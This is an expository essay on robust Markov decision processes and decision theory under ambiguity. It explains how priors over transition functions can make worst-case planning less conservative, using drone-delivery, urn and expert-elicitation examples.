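# Using prior likelihoods over transition functions to make robust decisions less conservative

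## Why worst-case planning can be too cautious

Robust planning studies how to choose a course of action when the model behind the choice may be wrong. The usual method lists every version of the world that seems possible and picks the plan whose worst result over the list is best. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea for repeated decisions back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, though the field became active only in the mid-2000s. If the true world is on the list, the method guarantees that the plan does at least as well as its worst listed result. But it gives a barely credible version of the world the same weight as a very likely one, so the plan can be far more cautious than anyone who knew the odds would want.

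### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated choice. At each step, the planner sees the current state s and takes an action a. The world then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and the planner receives a reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. The transition function P is the full table of these probabilities, so it is one complete candidate for how the world behaves.

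A policy is a rule that says which action to take. The simplest policies are stationary and deterministic, which means they always take the same action in a given state. Others randomise between actions or choose based on the whole history so far. Policies are compared by their total reward over time. Later rewards are usually discounted by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The return R(π, P) is the expected discounted total that policy π earns when P is the true transition function. The value function v(s) gives the same total for each starting state s.

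If the planner knows P, finding the best policy comes down to solving the Bellman equation:

v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action there plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Because the unknown v appears on both sides of this equation, it can be solved by a simple procedure called value iteration, which starts from any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below 1% of its initial size. Taking the maximising action in every state then gives a policy that is optimal from every starting state, and no policy that randomises or depends on the past can do better.

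### Planning against a set

In practice the probabilities come from limited data or from somebody's judgement. The planner could take the best estimate and treat it as the truth. But a policy's return depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, and a policy that does well under the estimate may do badly under a close neighbour. A robust MDP therefore replaces the single P with an uncertainty set U of transition functions (many papers say "ambiguity set"). U might contain, for example, every transition function whose entries all lie within 0.05 of their estimates. The robust planner then looks for the policy that achieves

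max over π of min over P in U of R(π, P).

Researchers often describe this as a game against an adversary, usually called nature, who sees the policy and then picks the most damaging member of U. The adversary is just a way to compute the policy's worst-case value over U. If U contains the true transition function with probability 95%, the policy achieves at least that value with probability at least 95%, which links robust MDPs to percentile guarantees.

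When the worst case may be picked separately for each state and action, the Bellman equation needs only one change:

v(s) = maxₐ minₚ Σₛ′ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)], with p ranging over U(s, a)

Here U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that U allows after action a in state s. Robust value iteration solves the equation as follows:

1. Start with a guess for v, say zero in every state.
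2. For each state and action, search U(s, a) for the distribution that makes the expected reward plus discounted value as low as possible under the current guess.
3. In each state, find the action whose lowest figure is highest, and take that figure as the state's new value.
4. Go back to step 2 until the values settle. The actions that win the last round make up the robust policy.

Only the search in step 2 is new. Its difficulty depends on the shape of U, but it is easy with intervals. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that sorts the next states from worst to best, gives each one its lower bound, and then assigns the remaining probability in that order, raising each state to its upper bound before moving to the next. Suppose an action can lead to states worth 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities in [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.3,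 0.7]. The lower bounds add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4. The worst state gets 0.2 of this, which brings it to its upper bound, and the middle state gets the other 0.2. The worst distribution is therefore 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, with an expected value of 5. A planner that assumed probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would have expected 6.5.

### Rectangular sets

The robust equation assumes that the adversary's choices in one state don't limit its choices in another. Sets of transition functions with this property are called rectangular, because in a rectangle every permitted horizontal coordinate can be paired with every permitted vertical one. A set is rectangular by state and action if the adversary can choose independently for each state-action pair. It is rectangular by state if the adversary can choose independently for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be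 linked.

In an example from Suilen and colleagues, x and y are unknown probabilities for two actions in the same state, and z is an unknown probability in another state. If each may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the uncertainty set is rectangular by state and action. If y must equal 2x, the set is rectangular only by state. If z must also equal x, it is not rectangular at all, because fixing the probabilities in one state fixes them in the other.

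Planners accept rectangularity mostly because the problem is hard to solve without it. For general sets, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works. Grand-Clément gives a proof that turns the problem of finding a round trip through every node of a network into a question about worst-case return. The best policy may also have to depend on the whole history. If U is rectangular by state and convex, so that it contains every weighted average of its members, a stationary policy is enough, though it may have to randomise. If U is rectangular by state and action, a stationary policy that doesn't randomise is enough.

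If the real set is not rectangular, the planner can replace it with its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This is safe because the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, but it also causes much of the excess caution.

### Static and resampled uncertainty

Uncertainty is static if one unknown transition function holds throughout. It is resampled if a new one applies at every step, whether drawn at random or, in the worst-case version, chosen by the adversary. Suilen and colleagues call the adversary's version "dynamic".

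A small example in Grand-Clément's notes shows how much this matters. From a start state, one action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0; both states then return to the start. The planner does not know which action is which. Under static uncertainty, it can choose at random once, see where the action leads, and pick correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, this gives a worst-case return of 4.29. If the adversary may swap the actions at every visit, the planner learns nothing useful from the first observation and can do no better than choose at random each time, for a return of 2.37.

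If a new transition function is instead drawn independently at each step from a known distribution, Grand-Clément shows that the return depends only on the average of that distribution. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with the average as its transition function. But under static uncertainty, maximising the average return is intractable in general, even with only two candidate transition functions, because a good policy has to learn which candidate is true while acting.

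For uncertainty sets that are rectangular by state and action, the worst-case value is the same whether the transition function is unknown but fixed (static uncertainty) or an adversary can change it at every step. This simplifies computation, but it also means that a planner using such a set prepares for the transition function to change at any step, even when the true one is fixed.

### Where the excess caution comes from

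In this literature, conservatism means either the return a planner gives up by guarding against implausible transition functions, or the resulting gap between the promised return and the true one. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, name two causes: uncertainty sets that are too large, and rectangularity, which lets the adversary combine worst cases that cannot occur together. Even when the set is tight and contains no impossible combinations, worst-case planning can still be too conservative, because the minimum return over the set does not depend on how likely each transition function is.

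Uncertainty sets can be too large because of how they are constructed. A common method, which Derman and colleagues describe, draws a ball around the average next-state distribution for each state-action pair. It makes the balls large enough that, with a probability of, say, 95%, every ball contains the true distribution for its pair. To guarantee this, it splits the permitted 5% of error equally among the pairs. With 1,000 pairs, each ball can have at most a 0.005% chance of missing the true distribution, so all the balls must be larger, including those for states the policy will rarely visit. More data or a better construction shrinks them, so this cause of excess caution is at least partly technical.

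A two-leg flight is a simple example of the damage from incompatible worst cases. Suppose a drone flies east to a village and then west back to its depot, and the wind blows either from the west or from the east all day. In this invented example, each leg succeeds with probability 0.99 in a tailwind and 0.80 in a headwind. Whichever way the wind blows, the drone has a tailwind on one leg and a headwind on the other, so the round trip always has the same probability of success, 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792.

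Solving the robust Bellman equation backwards starts at the village, where the worst wind for the flight home is a headwind, so the value is 0.80. At the depot, the worst wind for the flight out is also a headwind, so the value there is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The wind would have to reverse while the drone was at the village for both flights to face a headwind, but the equation cannot account for this. The rectangular extension of the two real winds has four members, and one of the two it adds blows against the drone both ways.

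The error can change the decision as well as the forecast. If a van could make the same delivery with probability 0.70, the rectangular planner would send the van, although the drone is better in either wind. The gap also widens with repetition. Five round trips all succeed with probability 0.31 in either real wind, but with probability 0.11 under the rectangular adversary. The rectangular answer is too cautious because the wind is unknown but fixed; if it can turn between legs, 0.64 is the correct worst case.

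Derman and colleagues make the same point with chess. A player prepares for an opponent by writing down a set of models of how that opponent might play. A rectangular worst case assumes the most damaging reply in each board position separately, even though some of those positions could never arise in the same game. The problem can even appear within a single state. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, one unknown number governs two actions, and values that are bad for one action are good for the other. The planner can guarantee an expected reward of only 55 if an adversary sees the action before setting the number, but 75 if the adversary must set the number first. Some methods narrow such gaps by limiting how many states may deviate from their estimates at once.

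### A drone and a storm

An invented example, used throughout, illustrates how worst-case planning ignores likelihood. A drone must deliver a parcel by either a short route over open water or a long route along a valley. The weather is calm, windy or stormy, and stays the same for the whole flight. A forecaster supplies a prior, which gives the probability of each kind of weather before any further data come in.

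| Weather | Prior | Short route succeeds | Long route succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Wind | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Storm | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

This problem is a small MDP with one choice, made at the depot, and a reward of 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 for a lost one. Each of the three kinds of weather corresponds to one transition function. Suilen and colleagues call a model with a finite list of candidate transition functions, one of which holds throughout, a multi-environment MDP.

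The worst case for either route is a storm, in which the short route succeeds with probability 0.30 and the long route with 0.80, so the robust planner takes the long route. Neither of the other two causes applies here. The set contains only three real kinds of weather, and because a storm is the worst weather for both routes, the adversary does not combine conditions that could not occur together. But the short route is better in calm and in wind, which make up 99% of cases. Averaged over the prior, it succeeds with probability 0.9795 and the long route with 0.9278. Over 1,000 deliveries, the short route would lose about 21 parcels and the long route about 72.

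The robust planner's choice depends only on whether the storm is on the list. Without the storm, the worst case is wind, and the short route wins by 0.95 to 0.92. With it, the planner takes the long route, even if storms come only once in a million flights. The long route is better on average only when the probability of a storm is above about 10%, ten times the forecast (assuming calm and wind keep their ratio of ten to one).

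The short route may still be the wrong choice. An operator who carries blood for transfusion may care a great deal about that 1%, and measures such as percentile guarantees and conditional value-at-risk (the average return over a stated worst fraction of cases) can express this concern. The forecaster's 0.01 may also be inaccurate, since storms are rare and the records are short. But the plain worst case does not weigh these considerations against one another, because it ignores the probabilities in the table's second column.

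### Breaking ties without a prior

One remedy does not require probabilities over the set of transition functions. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) argue that planning only for a hostile wind is too conservative because wind does not react to a drone's policy. They observe that several policies may share the best worst-case return but perform differently under other transition functions. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every transition function in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They propose choosing a best-effort policy from among those with the best worst-case return, and they prove that such a policy always exists when the set is rectangular by state.

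Their smallest example has two actions that can lead to a rewarding state, one with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so neither action reaches the rewarding state and every policy is robustly optimal. But the second action is better for every other value of ξ, and only the policy that always takes it is best-effort.

To find such policies, the method first runs robust value iteration. If policies tie, it runs value iteration again on those policies alone, under the most favourable transition function. If policies still tie, it compares how quickly each one's value changes as the probabilities move away from the two extremes. Abate and colleagues tested the favourable-case step with PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, on grids where an agent may slip. For each direction, the agent had two moves with the same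 worst-case chance of slipping, but one might have a lower chance of slipping. PRISM on its own tended to keep whichever move the model listed first. It picked the better move in 21 to 23% of states when that move was listed second, and in 85 to 90% when it was listed first. With the extra step, it picked the better move in every state in every test. On grids of 10,000 states, the extra step increased the running time from about 50 seconds to about 56.

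The tie-break takes little computation and doesn't worsen the worst case, so there is little reason to leave it out. But it only changes the result when more than one policy is robustly optimal. Abate and colleagues prove that a single robustly optimal policy is already best-effort, so the method returns it unchanged. In the drone example, the long route succeeds in a storm with probability 0.80 and the short route with probability 0.30, so the drone still takes the long route. If the long route's probability were 0.31 instead, it would still be the only robust optimum. The planner would give up six percentage points in calm weather and three in wind to gain one in a storm that almost never comes. At exactly 0.30, the routes would tie in the worst case, and the planner would choose the short route because it dominates. Abate and colleagues leave two extensions to future work, which are widening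 the search to policies that are close to robustly optimal and putting a prior over the uncertainty set.

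## Whether it is rational to combine a prior with a worst case

Both Bayesians and maximin reasoners, who rank plans by their worst result, object to putting a prior over the uncertainty set. Bayesians will say that anyone who has a prior should maximise the expected return and ignore the worst case. Maximin reasoners will say that a prior nobody can defend should not influence the choice at all. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly for single choices rather than MDPs, and several of the compromise rules they proposed reappear in robust planning.

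### The case for a single prior

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, sets out the Bayesian view of belief and choice. A rational person gives each event a single probability, following the laws of probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much she values each outcome. On this view, the drone should take the short route.

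The best-known argument for this view is the Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if a storm comes, and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if no storm comes. She pays 1.20 for the pair and collects 1 whatever the weather, so she is guaranteed to lose 0.20. A general theorem states that a person who names one price for each ticket, at which she would either buy or sell, is safe from a guaranteed loss exactly when her prices obey the laws of probability.

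Another argument starts from conditions that a rational person's preferences should meet. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, if two plans have the same result whenever some event happens, that result should not affect which plan she prefers. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that break this principle. A third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather win a prize on red than on black, because they know the chance of red. Many of them would also rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that black and yellow make up two thirds of the balls. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also win on yellow, so under the principle their preference should not switch. No single prior fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and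 the second requires black to be more likely than red. A strict Bayesian concludes that these people are making a mistake.

Hill adds that the Bayesian approach has a practical advantage because it keeps probabilities separate from values. A forecaster can supply the odds of a storm while the operator decides what a lost parcel costs.

### The case for the worst case

The best argument for maximin is that expected utility doesn't depend on how well the evidence supports a probability. Hill imagines two urns of black and white balls. Someone has watched a million draws from one urn, half of them black, and knows nothing about the mix in the other. A Bayesian who puts the chance of black at one half for both must be indifferent between bets on the two urns. Hill also imagines a doctor who puts the chance of a disease at two thirds for each of two patients. One patient's tests all support that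 figure, while the other's contradict one another. Expected utility requires the same invasive treatment for both, and Hill asks whether it would be unreasonable to be more careful with the patient whose tests conflict. A forecaster's 1% chance of a storm could likewise come from forty years of records or from a guess, and the expected return would be the same either way.

The Dutch book argument does not rule out this kind of care, because it assumes that a person would buy and sell a bet at the same price. Hill sees no reason why she must. If she knows that an urn of 100 balls holds at least 10 black and 20 white ones, she might pay up to $0.1 million for a $1 million bet on black and refuse to sell the bet for less than $0.8 million. Someone who sets her buying and selling prices by the lowest and highest probabilities in a set also avoids certain loss.

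Pure maximin has problems too. A person who knows nothing about an urn, and so admits every probability of black from 0 to 1, must refuse to pay anything for a bet on black, whether the prize is $1 or $1 billion. Maximin also requires her to decide which possibilities to consider. A planner who lists calm, wind and storm but leaves out a meteor strike has judged the strike too unlikely to matter, which amounts to using a prior with only two grades. If plausibility determines what goes on the list, it is hard to justify ignoring it afterwards.

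### Rules that use both

The two extensions that Abate and colleagues left to future work had already come together in statistics. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, keep only those procedures whose worst case is within a given amount of the best achievable one. Among these, they choose the procedure that does best on average under a prior guessed from experience. For an MDP, let μ(P) be the prior probability of transition function P, m the highest worst-case return that any policy achieves, and ε the amount of it that the planner is willing to give up. The rule is then:

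maximise Σ_P μ(P) R(π, P) over the policies π with min over P in U of R(π, P) ≥ m − ε

When ε = 0, the prior only breaks ties between robustly optimal policies, and when ε is large enough, only the expected return matters. For the drone, m is 0.80, so an operator who wants a worst-case success rate of at least 0.5 sets ε to 0.3. This rules out the short route, and the drone takes the long one. If the operator can choose the route at random before take-off, taking the short route with probability 0.6 gives a success rate of exactly 0.50 in a storm and raises the average from 0.928 to 0.959.

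Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1982), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, use plausibility earlier in the process. They grade each candidate distribution by its epistemic reliability, meaning how well the available information supports it. They then drop those below a threshold and apply maximin to the rest. Suppose the drone's operator uses prior probability as the measure of reliability and drops anything below 2%. This removes the storm, so maximin picks the short route.

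So the drone takes different routes under the two compromises, though both lie between the same extremes. Hodges and Lehmann's floor limits how badly the drone may do in a storm, however improbable the storm is. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's threshold excludes the storm from consideration, so their rule sets no such limit.

Prior probability is only a rough stand-in for reliability, though, because a storm model could have a prior of 0.01 for different reasons. If good records show a storm on one day in a hundred, the risk is well documented and the operator has no grounds for calling it unreliable. Dropping the model makes more sense if one adviser has proposed it and all the others doubt it.

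Gärdenfors and Sahlin give no formula for how strict the threshold should be in a given decision. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) makes strictness depend on the stakes, so that the more a decision matters, the more confidence a belief needs before it can be used. He represents confidence by nested sets of probability distributions. A judgement that holds throughout a large set deserves more confidence than one that holds only in a small set. His "cautiousness coefficient" is a function that assigns a set to each level of stakes, and in the version he studies most closely, the decision maker applies maximin over that set. An operator could consider only calm and wind when sending a parcel of socks, which gives the short route, and also consider the storm when sending a parcel of blood, which gives the long route.

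Hill's example is an urn with a million balls. A governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are red. One bet pays $10,000 on blue and costs $1 million on red. Its worst-case expected value is −$100 if the governor relies only on what he knows for certain, and $9,989.90 if he trusts the advisers. A bigger bet multiplies both amounts by 1,000. Anyone who applies maximin to one fixed set of possible urn contents must accept both bets or reject both. Hill's governor accepts the small bet on his advisers' word but rejects the big one, because with $1 billion at risk he relies only on what he knows for certain. In a robust MDP, likewise, multiplying every reward by 1,000 never changes the robust policy, and it doesn't change the policy with the highest expected return either.

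*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) uses data to prune the set of theories. A theory stays in if it gave the observed data at least α times the probability that the best-fitting theory did, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1 only the best-fitting theory stays, and with α near 0 almost all of them do. The test is repeated after every observation, so a theory that dropped out can come back. Suppose a drone's barometer shows a reading that occurs with probability 0.50 in calm weather, 0.40 in wind and 0.02 before a storm. The storm's ratio is 0.04, so the operator drops it with α = 0.1 and keeps it with α = 0.01. Before the first reading nothing drops out, however small the forecaster's prior for a storm, because this simple form of the rule takes account of expert opinion only if the planner treats it as data.

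Their model also separates what a person can learn from what she can't. In one of their examples, each urn in a sequence holds five balls. A single coin toss fixes the colour of one ball for the whole sequence, and somebody replaces the other four before every draw. She gradually learns the colour of the fixed ball from the draws, but nothing about the next four. After five draws, three of them black, a person with α = 0.1 puts the probability that the fixed ball is black somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Static and resampled uncertainty differ in the same way. Data can reduce the need for worst-case reasoning about a transition function that stays fixed, but not about one that keeps changing unpredictably.

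Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, drop no model at all. Translated to policies, their formula is:

V(π) = Σ_P μ(P) φ(R(π, P))

Here φ is an increasing function. If it is linear, the planner is an ordinary Bayesian. If it is concave, meaning that it flattens as returns rise, a loss under one model outweighs an equal gain under an equally likely model. With the convenient choice φ(x) = −e^(−cx)/c, the planner becomes more cautious as c grows and approaches maximin in the limit. The drone switches from the short route to the long one when c passes about 5.3.

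In a 2003 draft, Klibanoff and colleagues explain why somebody might reason this way. A manager may guess that a particular expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. She trusts that 20% much less than a 20% chance in a lottery with known odds, so she treats it more cautiously. They also point out a weakness of maximin over a set. A person with a larger set may know less or may be more cautious, and the set alone does not show which. Their formula separates the two by representing beliefs with μ and caution with φ.

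Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, return to worst cases over a set, but derive the set from a prior and a separate measure of caution. In one version, they take the worst case over every reweighting of the prior that gives no model more than a fixed multiple of its prior probability. If the multiple is 5, the storm's weight can rise to 5% and the drone still takes the short route, but if it is 10, the weight can rise to 10% and the drone takes the long one. Van Oosten and Wang wanted a method that also works when people judge results by something other than expected utility, such as expected shortfall (another name for conditional value-at-risk), a standard risk measure in banking. They show that averaging expected shortfall over the models is flawed, because wider disagreement among the models can make a plan look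 safer. With their method, the set shrinks as data concentrate the posterior, and the extra caution disappears.

### Whether the thresholds are arbitrary

All these rules contain a number that the evidence does not determine, whether a floor, a cut-off, a value of α or the curvature of φ. A critic can fairly ask why the floor is 0.5 and not 0.4. Hill answers that such a number expresses an attitude, much as a utility function does, and so should be chosen by whoever is responsible for the consequences. Ordinary robust planning also requires such a choice, such as whether the uncertainty set should cover the truth with probability 95% or 99%.

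Often the exact threshold doesn't affect the decision. For the drone, any floor above 0.30 and up to 0.80 gives the long route when the operator doesn't draw lots, and any reliability cut-off from just above 1% up to 90% gives the short one. Some thresholds can also be expressed as significance levels. Epstein and Schneider show that in simple cases their test is the standard likelihood-ratio test with a critical value of −2 log α, so an α of about 0.15 corresponds to the usual 5% level.

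A cut-off on prior probability has a worse flaw, which can't be defended as a matter of attitude. The decision can change when the same possibilities are divided more finely. Suppose the chance of a storm is 20%, and a forecaster divides storms into twenty kinds with a probability of 1% each. A cut-off of 2% would keep storms as a single entry, but it removes all twenty kinds. The drone then takes the short route, although the long route is better on average when storms are that common. Hodges and Lehmann's floor, the smooth formula and the likelihood-ratio test all avoid this problem, because splitting a model into identical copies doesn't change its worst case, its total weight or how well it fits the data.

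### Changing plans on the way

Worst-case reasoning can also lead a planner to abandon a good plan halfway through. In the earlier example of the two-leg flight in an unchanging wind, suppose a truck at the village can bring the drone home with probability 0.85. At the depot, flying both ways guarantees 0.792, while flying out and taking the truck back guarantees 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, so the operator plans to fly both ways. But once the drone reaches the village, the one remaining flight has a worst case of 0.80, and the truck looks better. If she switches, the guarantee for the whole trip falls to 0.68, which is lower than the 0.70 for the van she rejected at the start.

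A Bayesian who gives the two winds equal odds carries on as planned after a safe arrival, because she then rates the flight home at 0.885, above the truck.

The cautious operator can avoid this problem by committing to the original plan, or by foreseeing the switch and sending the van. The robust Bellman equation leads to the second choice, because it values the drone's trip at 0.68. Epstein and Schneider also make their model consistent by defining the value of a plan one step at a time. So although a rectangular set is overly cautious, a planner who uses one never wants to change the plan. Commitment is often easier for machines than for people, because a drone can run the program it took off with. It loses this advantage if its software recomputes the worst case at every stop.

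Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, think such problems discredit the whole approach. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as letting sunk costs matter or avoiding information. An invented bet shows how someone who judges options by their worst case could come to avoid information. She can take a sure 0.4, or she can bet that a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias will land the same way, which pays 1 if she is right. The chance of a match is one half whatever the bias, so she takes the bet. But once she sees the fair coin land, the chance that the other coin will match it could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is now 0, so she switches to the sure 0.4 whichever side came up. Seeing the coin therefore lowers the value of her choice from 0.5 to 0.4,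 and she would pay up to 0.1 to avoid seeing it.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that the existing theories had failed to justify Ellsberg's choices. But he holds that a rational person under such uncertainty aims at robustness, and that robust choice depends on context, so it may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions. The coin bet gives this reply some support, because the fair coin protects the person against every possible bias of the other coin only until it lands. Her situation then changes, even though she has learned nothing about the bias. However, the reply does not make her better off, and a Bayesian would still never pay to avoid looking at the result.

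Al-Najjar and Weinstein also complain that the theories lack a useful account of how to update beliefs. Epstein and Schneider's repeated pruning is one such account. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposes another, in which a person who receives surprising news keeps the conditional beliefs she is more confident in and gives up only those she is less sure of. A further objection in *The ambiguity aversion literature* is harder to answer. It is that people learn to be wary where somebody can rig the odds, and then carry the habit over to urns that nobody has tampered with. Planning against a hostile nature may be a similar mistake when the uncertainty comes from the weather.

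Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, works out when a decision maker can safely recompute the worst case after each new piece of data. In Lim's example, a study measures a policy's effect in one population, and a decision maker must decide whether to adopt the policy in another. The effect in the study population is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and the effect in the other population is within 1 of the effect in the study population. The decision maker also believes that the average effect in the other population is zero, so adopting the policy has an expected effect of 0 under every prior in her set. If she expects a harm of 3 when the study effect is −2, she must therefore expect a benefit of 3 when it is 2.

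Now suppose the study always shows which case holds, and she judges approval separately after each result. After the bad result she assumes a harm of 3, and after the good result a benefit of only 1. The average is −1, although none of her original priors allowed that combination. If the study is right with probability p, the expected loss from always approving is 2p − 1, so approval looks worse as the study becomes more accurate.

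This is the same error as assuming a headwind on both legs of the flight. Lim proves that judging each result separately amounts to planning against the rectangular extension of the original beliefs. The extension adds no new beliefs only when the original set has a property Lim calls partially identified ambiguity. Roughly, the person's doubts about what the data cannot settle must be able to vary separately for each thing the data can settle. The belief about the average effect breaks this condition because it ties the good case to the bad one. Where such ties exist, Lim recommends taking the worst case over the whole plan before the data arrive, although the planner may later be tempted to depart from the plan. The same applies to a planner whose prior links the transition probabilities in different states.

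### Doubts about the prior itself

If a planner can doubt the transition function, she can also doubt her prior over transition functions, then her probabilities for different priors, and so on without end. This regress is harmless for a Bayesian, because a policy's expected return under several weighted priors equals its expected return under their weighted average. For example, if she trusts two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of a storm at 1% and the other at 5%, she plans with 3%. The priors can be averaged in the same way in the smooth formula, because V(π) is also a weighted sum over the prior. A further level matters only if the planner applies extra caution to it.

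Defenders of the smooth formula therefore have to explain why extra caution belongs at one level and no higher. Klibanoff and colleagues assume that people evaluate bets on which model is right by ordinary expected utility. A critic may wonder why someone who distrusts unknown odds would apply no extra caution to those bets. Larry Epstein challenged the smooth model in 2010 with Ellsberg-style thought experiments. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that the model handles them naturally and that they create no paradox.

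A better reason for stopping there is that observation can settle which model is right. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give axioms for the smooth formula and study the special case in which a person believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. Under static uncertainty, flights can reveal the true transition probabilities for every state and action that the drone tries often enough, but no number of flights can show which prior the forecaster should have had.

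Gärdenfors and Sahlin, and later Hill, also leave less room for the regress, because their rules only require the operator to rank the evidence. She must say that the evidence for calm weather is better than the evidence for a storm, but not by how much. She can still get the ranking wrong, just as a forecaster can get the numbers wrong, and one remedy is to take a worst case over several priors. Van Oosten and Wang distinguish doubt about which listed model is right from the possibility that all of them are wrong, and they add a separate safeguard against the second problem.

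## Turning expert opinion and data into a prior over transition functions

A transition function with 100 states and four actions is a table of 40,000 entries. A prior is a distribution over all the ways of filling in that table. No expert can specify this distribution entry by entry, so the planner chooses a form of prior that needs only a few judgements. The form also determines how much an observation in one state changes beliefs about the others.

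### Forms a prior can take

The simplest prior is a finite list of complete transition functions with a weight for each, like the drone's three kinds of weather. It suits problems in which experts think in scenarios. The states can depend on each other as strongly as the listed models require. In the two-leg flight, for example, a drone that meets a headwind on the way out is certain to meet a tailwind on the way back. To update the weights, the planner multiplies each by the probability of the data under that model and rescales them to add up to 1. The barometer reading from the earlier example, which is rare before a storm, cuts the storm's weight from 1% to 0.04%. The drawback is that no amount of data can add a model the experts left off the list.

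An uncertain parametric MDP suits a planner who knows how the system works but not the values of a few constants that determine its transition probabilities. The prior is a distribution over those constants. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) gives an example from stock control. A shop holds five items, and demand follows a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean. The prior for the mean is also normal, centred on 3. Because the mean determines the probability of every next stock level, each day's sales can be used to update all the transition probabilities, provided that mean demand is the same in every state.

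If the planner knows nothing about the mechanism, she can give each state-action pair its own Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. (With two outcomes it is called a beta distribution.) She updates it by adding the number of times she observed each outcome to that outcome's parameter. But if the Dirichlets are independent, data from one pair don't change her beliefs about any other, so she learns nothing about states she has not visited.

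Hierarchical models lie between shared parameters and full independence. Each state has its own probability, but these probabilities all come from a common distribution, which the planner also learns. Suppose records from many landing sites show that the chance of a dangerous gust varies from site to site roughly as a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 18, which has a mean of 0.1. At a new site, one of the first two landings encounters a dangerous gust. The estimate for that site is (2 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 0.14, whereas a uniform prior for that site alone would give 0.5. After 100 gusts in 200 landings, the hierarchical estimate is 0.46, because the site's own record outweighs the records from other sites.

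Petrik and Russell's experiments suggest the form of the prior matters a lot. On a standard test problem with a uniform Dirichlet prior, uncertainty sets built from the posterior gave only slightly tighter guarantees than sets built without any prior. The gain was much larger in the stock example, where the prior described how demand works. However, they drew the true demand in that test from the prior, so the prior was correct by construction.

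### Asking the experts

*elicito* (2025) describes a software package for elicitation and divides the process into four standard stages: choosing the experts and the questions, asking the questions, fitting a distribution to the answers, and checking the result. Questions work best when they concern things an expert could observe. For example, it is easier for a pilot to say how many of the next 100 flights will probably meet a headwind than to give the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.

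Interviews can distort experts' answers, for example through anchoring, in which a figure mentioned in the question pulls the answer towards it. *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty* (2025) describes an alternative that infers experts' beliefs from decisions they make routinely, such as those of a parole board. A drone operator could likewise study when dispatchers hold flights back. But a dispatcher who cancels often may think storms are likely or may dislike losing parcels. A prior inferred from her decisions could therefore include her caution as well as her beliefs, and planning for the worst case would then count that caution twice.

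The best-documented interview method is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each unknown quantity. They do the same for calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values fall below her 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% above her 95th percentile. Her statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as she did.

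Suppose an expert gives 90% intervals for ten questions. If eight intervals contain the true value, with one true value below its interval and one above, the expert's accuracy score is about 0.83. If only four do, with three true values below and three above, the score is about 0.002. The analyst weights each expert by the product of this score and a second score, which is higher for narrower intervals. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

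### How well calibrated experts are

Most experts do badly on this test. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 panels with 530 experts, and a standard test at the 5% level rejected about three quarters of the experts as inaccurate. The usual fault is overconfidence. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts from the same panels and found that the true values fell too often in the extreme percentiles and that underconfidence was rare.

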